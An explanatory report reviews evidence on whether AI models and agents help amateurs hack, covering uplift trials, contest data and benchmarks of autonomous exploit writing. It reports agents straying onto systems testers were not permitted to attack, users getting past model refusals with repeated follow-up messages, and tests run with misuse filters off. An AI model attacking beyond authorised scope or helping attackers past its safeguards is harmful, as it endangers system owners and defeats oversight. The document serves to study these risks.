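# AI-written code, amateur hackers and attacks on AI companies

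## What breaking into a computer system takes, and what AI can now supply

Hacking, in its criminal sense, means getting into a computer system, or making it do something, without the owner's permission. People hack to steal money or data, to spy, to extort, to protest, and sometimes to see whether they can. For decades, doing it well took years of practice. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have changed that. They write computer code from requests in ordinary English, and many can now also run the code, read the result and try again. Researchers disagree about how much this helps an amateur, meaning someone with no professional or trained skill in breaking into systems. The question matters to AI companies, the firms that build, host or resell the models, because they supply the tools and because people want to break into their systems.

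A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Known flaws have been made public, usually along with a fix, but they stay useful to attackers because many owners install the fix late or never. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so even a careful owner has no fix to install.

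### The stages of an intrusion

An exploit is only one part of a break-in. The catalogue that most of the security industry uses, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides an intrusion into 14 stages. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council think tank, groups them into five. The attacker gathers information about possible targets, gets a foothold in one of them, and then tries to gain wider permissions and reach more valuable machines. The attacker then carries out the aim of the attack, such as copying files or encrypting them for ransom. The attacker also hides from the defenders throughout. The whole series is called an attack chain.

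Attackers often get the foothold without an exploit, by using a stolen password or sending a phishing email that tricks an employee into typing one into a fake login page. According to the IBM figures that DFRLab cites for 2023, phishing was the most common way in, while 11% of data breaches involved a zero-day. Amateurs who can't write an exploit have therefore always been able to break into some systems, though not those where nobody falls for the email.

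In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that demand the most time, effort or knowledge. They reason that AI matters most where it greatly reduces those demands. According to them, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are two of the stages that historically limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

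### Why exploits have been hard to write

A program that crashes when it receives strange input has a bug, and possibly a vulnerability. Turning the crash into control of the machine is a separate job, which people did by hand for most of the field's history. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) proposed defending software by filling it with extra, harmless bugs, so that attackers waste effort working out which ones they can use. This defence makes sense only if sorting useful bugs from useless ones is slow and laborious.

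Breaking in is hard partly because the attacker must understand how the target works internally. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that an exploit writer has to reason about a program as part of a larger system, each layer of which limits what the exploit can do. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) calls every exploit a "bespoke artifact" because it depends on how a particular program arranges its memory, on the type of processor, and on the protections in force. Those protections have multiplied. Modern systems, for example, shuffle the layout of a program's memory each time it starts and check that the program keeps to the paths its developers intended. An exploit that works once may therefore fail on another machine or on the next version of the same software.

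Professionals find this slow too. The American research institute RAND studied about 200 real exploits for its 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The median exploit took 22 days to develop and the slowest took two and a half years, according to Threatpost, a security news site. Developers also had to buy the products they meant to attack, build test set-ups and adapt each exploit to other versions. RAND still concluded that a serious attacker could afford a zero-day for almost any target. The difficulty was a much bigger obstacle for people without money or training than for governments.

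Beginners also cannot tell why something failed. A broken exploit may cause a crash or get no response, and the problem could be the idea, the code or a target that was never vulnerable. DFRLab saw this in June 2023, when four people, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games using either ChatGPT or a search engine. On one task, the chatbot returned a 30-character string with 25 characters in the right place, and the mistake was easy to overlook because the beginning and end were correct. One participant spent more than an hour pursuing a wrong approach because of an incorrect value. Four people are too few to measure anything, and that version of ChatGPT could not run code, but the episode shows that beginners need help working out what went wrong.

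Newer systems make the same sort of mistake at a higher level. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers set an AI system to attack well-protected software. It tried one published technique after another, learning that each was unsuitable only when it produced an error. A human expert could rule out the unsuitable techniques in advance, and a hint from one put the system back on course. The researchers conclude that complex vulnerabilities on hardened systems still call for human expertise at critical steps, at least for the models and targets they tried. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic restricted access to it at first, so the best model's abilities were not yet available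 to amateurs.

### From borrowed tools to code on request

Long before AI, amateurs got round the difficulty by running other people's programs. The security writer Bruce Schneier tells the history in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told the US Congress that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Their claim involved some bravado, but it rested on real skill. The amateurs, whom more expert hackers scornfully called "script kiddies", had very little skill. They used attack tools that others had written, without understanding the tools or the systems they were attacking, and as the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew.

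*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how sellers of hacking tools found that their customers needed help using them, and then that renting out the whole service paid better than selling the tool. By the 2010s, a would-be criminal could rent access to other people's hacked computers much as a small business rents web hosting.

Borrowed tools work only on the targets they were written for, and a script kiddie cannot repair one that fails. A chatbot reduces this dependence on other people's code by writing new code on request. An agent reduces it further. It is a language model set up to run commands, read the results and continue towards a goal with little human direction. *Rising From the Ashes* explains that exploit writing suits such a system because building an exploit is hard, but checking whether it worked is usually easy and gives a clear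 answer. An agent can fail fifty times and keep going, and the user need not understand any of the failures. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe the change for script kiddies, who once needed a better programmer to prepare the code for exploiting even a known flaw and can now have an agent write and run it.

### What else stands in an amateur's way

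Working code is one of several barriers for an attacker, and knowledge is another, closely related one. An attacker has to know what to look for and what an answer means. Participants in the DFRLab experiment found that much depended on finding the right question. Agents lower both barriers because a user can state a goal and leave the questions to the model.

Breaking into computer systems takes labour, which gets less attention than it deserves. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026), Sanabria describes the 2016 break-in at Uber. Two criminals paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked passwords, and it gave them more than 100,000 working logins to companies' private code stores. They ranked the companies by popularity and chose Uber. They had time to use only one other login before they were arrested. A shortage of criminals with time to spare protected the other companies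 on the list, and software that works unattended is well suited to filling that kind of shortage.

An amateur also needs access to a capable model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, offer access through an app or with an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service on the key owner's account. Providers safeguard this access with refusals, misuse detection, account bans and identity checks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, avoid most of these safeguards, but the larger ones need expensive hardware, as Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* points out. Black markets are not much help to a beginner either. Hughes and colleagues saw a rise during 2026 in scam offers of cut-price access to Claude on forums.

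An attacker also has to contend with active defenders, who watch a network for odd behaviour and remove intruders. Concealment means staying unnoticed during the attack and unidentified afterwards, and amateurs are often bad at it. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that common AI attack tools are blunt and cause bursts of unusual activity. Sanabria describes careless criminals who left the control panels of their hacking agents open to the internet, where researchers at the consulting firm NorForge read their instructions and saw what they had stolen.

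Making money from access to a computer system takes different skills from breaking in. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding skill matters little in much of cybercrime, and that growth depends on the dull work of administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. Since January 2026 they have seen forum members announce finished AI-assisted projects and then complain that they can't make money from them. An attacker who only wants to embarrass a company doesn't need to turn access into money.

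The last barrier is conscience and the fear of punishment. Schneier argues that few doctors murder people because the long training that teaches them how to poison someone also teaches them not to, and that people who get the ability without the training miss that lesson. AI doesn't change the criminal law. Using it may even raise a hacker's risk of being caught, since, as Hughes and colleagues note, a chatbot gives the police a way to watch what users do.

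### Why one strong stage is not enough

A small calculation shows how these barriers interact. Suppose an attack has five stages: finding a weakness, producing a working exploit, getting past active defenders, staying hidden, and turning the access into money. Give an amateur a 50% chance at each and treat the stages as independent. The chance of getting through all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

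Now let AI raise the two technical stages, finding the weakness and writing the exploit, to 95%:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

The amateur is three to four times as likely to succeed but still fails nearly nine times in ten. Perfect technical help would add little, because the other three stages cap the overall chance of success at 12.5%. Raising the chance at just one of those three stages to 95% would bring the overall chance to 21%. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mention the extreme case in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic report on misuse of the company's own models. The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero.

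The percentages are invented, and real stages are not independent. A company that neglects its updates probably neglects its monitoring too, so an attacker who gets through one stage is more likely to get through the next. If the five stages always succeeded or failed together, the starting chance would be 50% instead of 3%.

That calculation also covers only one target. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can try twenty, and on the same assumptions the chance of at least one success rises from 47% without AI to 91% with it. The criminals in Sanabria's account failed about 90% of the time and spent roughly $50 for each company they broke into.

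### Two expectations

Researchers are roughly divided over whether AI opens hacking to anyone or mostly helps those who already have skill. Their debate is about uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than a comparable person does without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people do what they could not do before, from throughput uplift, which lets them do more of what they could already do, and faster.

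The best support for the view that AI opens hacking to anyone comes from Sperisen and colleagues at RAND. An earlier RAND trial had found no statistically significant uplift for people using the chatbots of 2025. The team then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on models available to the public in April 2026. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves a break-in by finding a text string hidden in a practice system. The agent solved each in under an hour and all of them for less than $20, using instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The researchers stress that there were no active defenders. Guru and colleagues also support this view with their finding that, among 832 accounts Anthropic had banned, an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the company's risk score.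 However, Anthropic chose which accounts to include, and the score rates how worrying the misuse was, whether or not an attack succeeded.

Hughes and colleagues make the fullest case that AI mostly helps skilled hackers. Drawing on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, they found that, up to mid-2026, beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, while experienced members saved some time. They consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals adopt. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise sees the urgent problem as existing methods getting faster and cheaper. Defense One (2026) reported that the security firm Check Point had found attackers using AI in some form at every stage of an attack, though not yet for fully autonomous hacking.

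The two studies disagree partly because they examined different things. RAND tested whether an agent could carry out the technical stages of an attack on systems that did not respond to it. The forum study looked at people trying to make a living from crime, for whom the technical stages were seldom the main difficulty, so both findings could be right. Its data also come from open forums, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and an amateur who gets everything from an agent has little reason to post on one. The two views do lead to different predictions. If AI opens hacking to anyone, people with no history of it should start carrying out successful attacks, and beginners should close much of the gap with experts. The number of attacks should also grow if AI mostly multiplies existing skill, but the people behind them should stay much the same.

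## Trials that gave people AI help with hacking tasks

Researchers can't measure uplift directly, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with AI and without it. Instead, they recruit a group of people, give AI to some of them at random and set everyone the same tasks. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike in talent, experience and determination, and more so the larger the groups are. If the people with AI do clearly better, the AI is very probably the reason. Meta studied volunteers hacking with AI help in 2024, but the models of that time are now obsolete.

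### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI. Some participants were novices, and others had more relevant skills. RAND calls the second group technical participants. The challenges covered computer networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete operation.

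The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. The models could provide explanations and code, but participants had to do the hacking themselves.

On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it, and the difference for technical participants was 5 points. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

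AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only finishers is also less reliable than comparing whole groups, which random assignment makes alike at the start. If AI helps some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI will include slower people than the finishers without it, so the time AI saves any one person could be larger than these figures suggest.

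### Why an 18-point difference can be inconclusive

An 18-point difference sounds large, and in a trial of thousands it would be conclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that the 157 participants divided evenly by skill and by access to AI, which makes four groups of about 40. Suppose also that 30% of the novices without AI completed the easiest chain and 48% of those with it. Only the 18-point gap comes from the trial. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck if RAND repeated the trial with new people, is

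√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points.

The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, which gives 18 ± 21 points, or −3 to +39. The range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. It also includes an uplift of 39 points, which would be alarming, so a trial like this can't rule out a large effect. With these completion rates, RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real 18-point difference.

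Statistical significance depends on the completion rates as well as the group sizes. A rise from 5% to 23% is also 18 points, but it would be significant in groups of 40, because results vary less by chance when nearly everyone in one group fails.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more (18 versus 5), but chance variation in all four groups affects that difference. If the technical groups varied about as much as the novice groups, its 95% range would run from roughly −17 to +43, so novices might have gained far more than technical participants or somewhat less. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe their evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

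### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task along the way. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A novice who doesn't understand the first question may give up within the hour, but an explanation and an early success give them a reason to try the second, even if the chatbot is less useful there.

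If this pattern holds outside the trial, 2025-era AI would have increased the number of people who try to hack, and how long they persist, more than the number who succeed. People who get help with the first stage of an attack still have to get through the later ones. RAND advises companies to keep fixing known flaws and to expect more persistent attackers.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how one of its two authors, a computing student who had never hacked before, spent almost a year working through practice challenges with an AI agent. She then compared herself with 29 people who had attempted the same challenges from an Austrian competition. The agent made it easier to start, mainly by giving her an overview of an unfamiliar field and a structure to work within. She tried many strategies and spent little time on each. She had about six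 years of work experience running and engineering computer systems, which most amateurs lack, and a study of one person can't show how much the average beginner would gain.

Safeguards slowed some of RAND's participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured help from models with safeguards on, and models that never refused might have produced more uplift.

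Beginners may get most of the refusals. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, recorded how 38 players used an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest. Players with little experience using AI on security problems accounted for 91% of the refusals and similar errors, which the researchers attributed to badly worded requests. This could mean that safeguards work best against the least skilled users, or that beginners would get fewer refusals with practice.

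### Do novices or experts gain more?

The RAND trial doesn't settle this question, and the other studies' results appear to conflict. The clearest evidence for novices concerns reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each to study, with AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. They marked each person's written explanation out of eight and divided the mark by the minutes taken.

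AI nearly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. That brought them close to the experts, who averaged 0.08 and gained little from AI. Novices may have gained more partly because the models were good at naming code that carried out standard, published methods, many of which experts already know. The models gave such code a suitable name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people, although only 13 pieces of the program were of this kind. They did no better than people on the rest of the code. The models also reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, which misled some of the experts.

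These novices had two years' experience on average, so they were not comparable to amateur criminals. Their task was to read a program rather than break into a live system. The models were also older ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Experienced people gained a great deal from a coding agent in a more recent trial. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people who had done penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched them by experience in 20 pairs and gave a coding agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone then spent eight hours attacking a practice company network. Only its outer zone could be reached from the internet, and participants had to find their own way into the internal systems.

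Participants with the agent found 15.3 weaknesses on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the participant with the agent did better. Thirteen of the 20 participants with the agent (65%) got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without AI (15%). This gap of 50 percentage points is large enough to establish even with small groups. The formula used earlier, applied without accounting for the pairing, gives a 95% range of about 24 to 76 percentage points.

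The testers' own judgement still mattered. When the researchers ran the agent once with nobody directing it, it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average assisted tester, but never got past the outer zone. One participant stopped after the agent reported that no opportunities remained. Another received a similar report, told the agent to look more widely, and reached the internal systems. Someone working without AI had the best individual score in the trial.

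The agent also made testers more likely to stray onto systems they had no permission to attack. Fifteen of the 20 who had it did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 who didn't. Amateurs would presumably find it even harder to notice what an agent was attacking. The trial can't show how much an agent would help amateurs, because none took part. Only two of the 40 testers were in the lowest category of experience, and even they had worked on practical testing projects.

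### What the contest data adds

Competitions have far more participants than trials, but the players choose whether to use AI. The largest comparison is in the *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026 by Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training and runs hacking contests. In a three-day event in November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. At least one challenge was solved by 87 of the AI-assisted teams (73%) and 441 of the human-only teams (46%).

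The company then compared teams at different levels of the final ranking. The table shows how many times higher the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was, and how many times faster they were on the challenges they solved.

| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times higher | 1.4 times faster |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times higher | 2.9 times faster |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times higher | 4.1 times faster |

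The AI-assisted teams' advantage in challenges solved was therefore greatest when weaker teams were included and shrank towards the top, while their advantage in speed grew. Hack The Box says in a press release that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. One could conclude from this contest that AI mostly helps beginners, judging by challenges solved, or that it mostly helps experts, judging by speed.

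The solve-rate figures are averages of ratios, and a ratio can be large even when the difference in success rates is small. On the "very easy" challenges, 42.6% of AI-assisted attempts and 19.1% of human-only attempts succeeded, a gap of 23.5 points and a ratio of about 2.2. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a smaller gap of 14.2 points but a higher ratio of about 3.4. Ratios are also limited for strong teams, because a team that already solves half the challenges can at most double the number it solves. The best human-only team solved all 36, four more than the best AI-assisted team.

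A more serious problem is that the ranking came after the contest, so the tiers don't show how skilled people were before they had help. A beginner team that AI lifted into the top 10% counts as a top team. The top tier is also small, with only six teams (5% of 120). Teams that chose to enter with agents may also have been keener or better prepared from the start. At a 2026 contest, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams, but the company warns that this does not prove the agents caused the strong results. The company also advises employers to invest in training people to direct AI, which favours its own business.

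### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the tasks were. AI can make a visible difference only when a person would fail without it and can succeed with it. If professionals already complete a task 95% of the time, AI can raise their success rate by at most five percentage points, while novices have plenty of room to improve. If a task is so hard that novices fail even with help, only skilled people can benefit. RAND's easiest chain may have been close to the first case, while almost no one could complete its harder chains. In the penetration-testing trial, most experienced people failed to get into the practice network without AI, so they had a lot of room to improve.

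Whether the AI is a chatbot or an agent also matters. A chatbot mostly supplies knowledge, which experts need less of. An agent also does some of the work, and an expert with eight hours to search a large network can use all the help available. This may be why the experts in the reverse-engineering trial gained so little and the penetration testers gained so much, though the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

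The word "expert" can also mean someone who knows security or someone experienced in using AI for it. Tang and colleagues asked 41 contest players, all with access to AI, about both skills. Among players with little security knowledge, 64% of those with a lot of AI experience reached middling to high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one challenge or none. Skill with AI seems to have made up for some of the missing security knowledge.

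However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so those with high AI-experience scores had also practised hacking in some form. The groups were also small, and the study can't measure uplift because every player had AI. It does show that people used the same assistant very differently. Some weak players repeatedly submitted the entire challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked about 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts overall. One player with no previous knowledge kept asking questions, built on the answers, and finished second among the complete beginners. That player's main difficulty was not knowing what to ask, as it had been for DFRLab's participants in 2023.

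Most players, including skilled ones, ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the result, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Agents working without human help beat most of the human teams, and the best agent would have come second in the contest. When its developers let a person give it occasional hints, it solved two more challenges and would have come first. A beginner may therefore do best on self-contained puzzles by handing the work to an agent and interfering as little as possible. The penetration-testing trial suggests that an experienced person still helps on a large network, where the attacker has to choose among many routes.

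### Newer agents, real targets and long campaigns

Trials can't keep up with the models. By the time RAND published its results in May 2026, the chatbots its participants had used were well out of date, and its later retest found that agents could solve the same challenges almost unaided. The penetration-testing trial used a much newer agent but had no real beginners. Predicting what a novice could do with such an agent requires combining the results of both trials, and it is unclear whether a novice could direct the agent as the experienced testers did. A novice who can't tell that an agent has given up too early may believe it.

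The tasks also differ from real attacks. Someone playing a capture-the-flag challenge knows that a way in exists, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system with no useful weakness. The RAND challenges had no active defenders, and participants in an authorised study have no reason to fear arrest. These differences probably make the trials overstate how often an amateur would succeed against a well-run company. The differences matter less for neglected systems, which are more like the practice targets.

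An eight-hour trial can measure whether AI helps someone that day, but an amateur with a grudge or a hope of profit can keep going for months. AI's help with getting started could matter more over that time, because a person who doesn't give up on the first day has the chance to learn. But people who rely on an agent might learn very little and remain stuck where the agent fails.

Contest organisers can follow changes over longer periods, but they don't randomly assign players to use AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that players in its competition got faster at challenges that used to take a long time, and that more people took part in categories where novices had rarely succeeded. The organisers consider AI the most plausible main cause. Stronger entrants or better preparation could also explain the faster solutions, and novices who entered the difficult categories may not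 have solved any challenges in them.

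## Tests of AI models attacking practice systems

Most evidence about the newest models comes from tests with no human participants, because trials with people lag behind model releases. These tests measure what a model does when competent people set it up. An amateur might get less out of the same model.

### RAND's retest

The retest by Sperisen and colleagues does the most to close this gap, because the agent attempted challenges that people had already tried. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers intervened only to get the agent past hung processes.

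No novices took part in the retest. RAND infers that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same result, and thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. The researchers' instructions partly support this inference, because they contained no security expertise that a novice would lack. But the researchers knew what a solved challenge looked like and could recognise a stalled process, and a novice might not. A trial that gave novices the same agent and challenges would test the inference directly.

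The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents could attack real systems cheaply in the same way if the owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Because of this reuse, some of the retest's times and costs may be a little too low for an attacker starting from nothing.

### How long a task a model can complete

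RAND's challenges can't show how fast models are improving, because the agent solved all of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a set level of reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and had experts estimate the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks and worked out the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

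AISI reports progress as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year

A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the 8-month figure in late 2025 as an upper bound, based on models going back to early 2023. In February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Leaving out any one model moves that estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year. The research non-profit METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

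Then two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out well above the trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The models failed too rarely to show the task length at which they start to fail. AISI got a result only by limiting how much text a model could process on each task, which understates what the model can do. The institute could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

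### Attacks on whole networks

Short exercises leave out the work of moving through a network, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are practice networks with several machines to break into one after another. The larger of the two, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

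AI models get further in an attack when they use more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attack added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no levelling off. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, which many amateurs could afford.

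The newest results on long attacks come from the security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 59% of its attempts at ten multi-stage scenarios and succeeded at least once on nine of them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 27%. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, lists earlier scores on the same benchmark: 37% for Claude Mythos 5, 29% for Mythos Preview and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

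Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks four months after Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 was the stronger of the two models in RAND's retest. On the company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

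### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

An attacker using a known flaw can start from the published description and fix, while one looking for a zero-day has to search a program without knowing whether it contains a flaw. Most benchmarks test the use of known flaws, and some require much less than a full exploit.

The CyberGym benchmark contains 1,507 old software flaws. For each one, a model receives a description and has to produce an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired version. Producing this input is only the first part of writing an exploit. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic reported scores of 51% for Opus 4.5 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be usefully compared.

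*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. It uses 898 real flaws in widely used software, including the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with permissions it should not have, and proves success by retrieving a secret string. Another AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

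The researchers first switched off standard protections such as memory shuffling, then switched them on and ran the successful cases again.

| Model | Exploits with protections off (of 898) | Still successful with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
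| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, yet it exploited fewer than 2% of these flaws, and none with the protections on. Solving practice challenges is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model can write exploits for well-protected software. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours.

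The percentages understate the models' skill, because some of the 898 flaws are impossible to exploit. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that 60–70% were probably exploitable with protections off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of all the flaws. The researchers ran the tests with the providers' misuse filters off. GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit when it was given the standard instructions and OpenAI's normal filters were on.

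Scores rose quickly after that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's test set-up may have differed from the original. The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine with standard protections on.

Such scores could partly reflect memory, since a model may have read about old flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% to 39% strongly suggests memorisation, but it could also have occurred because ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be fully exploitable, while the newer set may contain some that are not. GPT-6 Astra still scored about seven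 times as high as its predecessor on flaws that neither is likely to have seen in training.

Anthropic's best-known figure for Mythos Preview also concerns exploit writing. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

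How quickly AI models can turn a newly released fix into an attack matters to ordinary companies because most attacks use known flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos built working exploits from 8 of 18 newly released Firefox fixes. Working from Windows fixes, it crashed the machine with 18 of 21 flaws in the core of the system and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. Companies often need longer than that to install a fix, because they test it first and may have to take systems offline.

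### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

Some of the evidence that models can discover flaws came up by accident. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string 226 times, but 69 of those times it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Wang and colleagues found that agents often came across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally an agent decided that the original was unusable and searched the program for another. Some of these flaws may have been familiar from training, because the software was old. An attacker can use any flaw that works, though, so for that purpose 226 is a better measure of the model's ability than 157, the number of times it succeeded with the flaw it was given.

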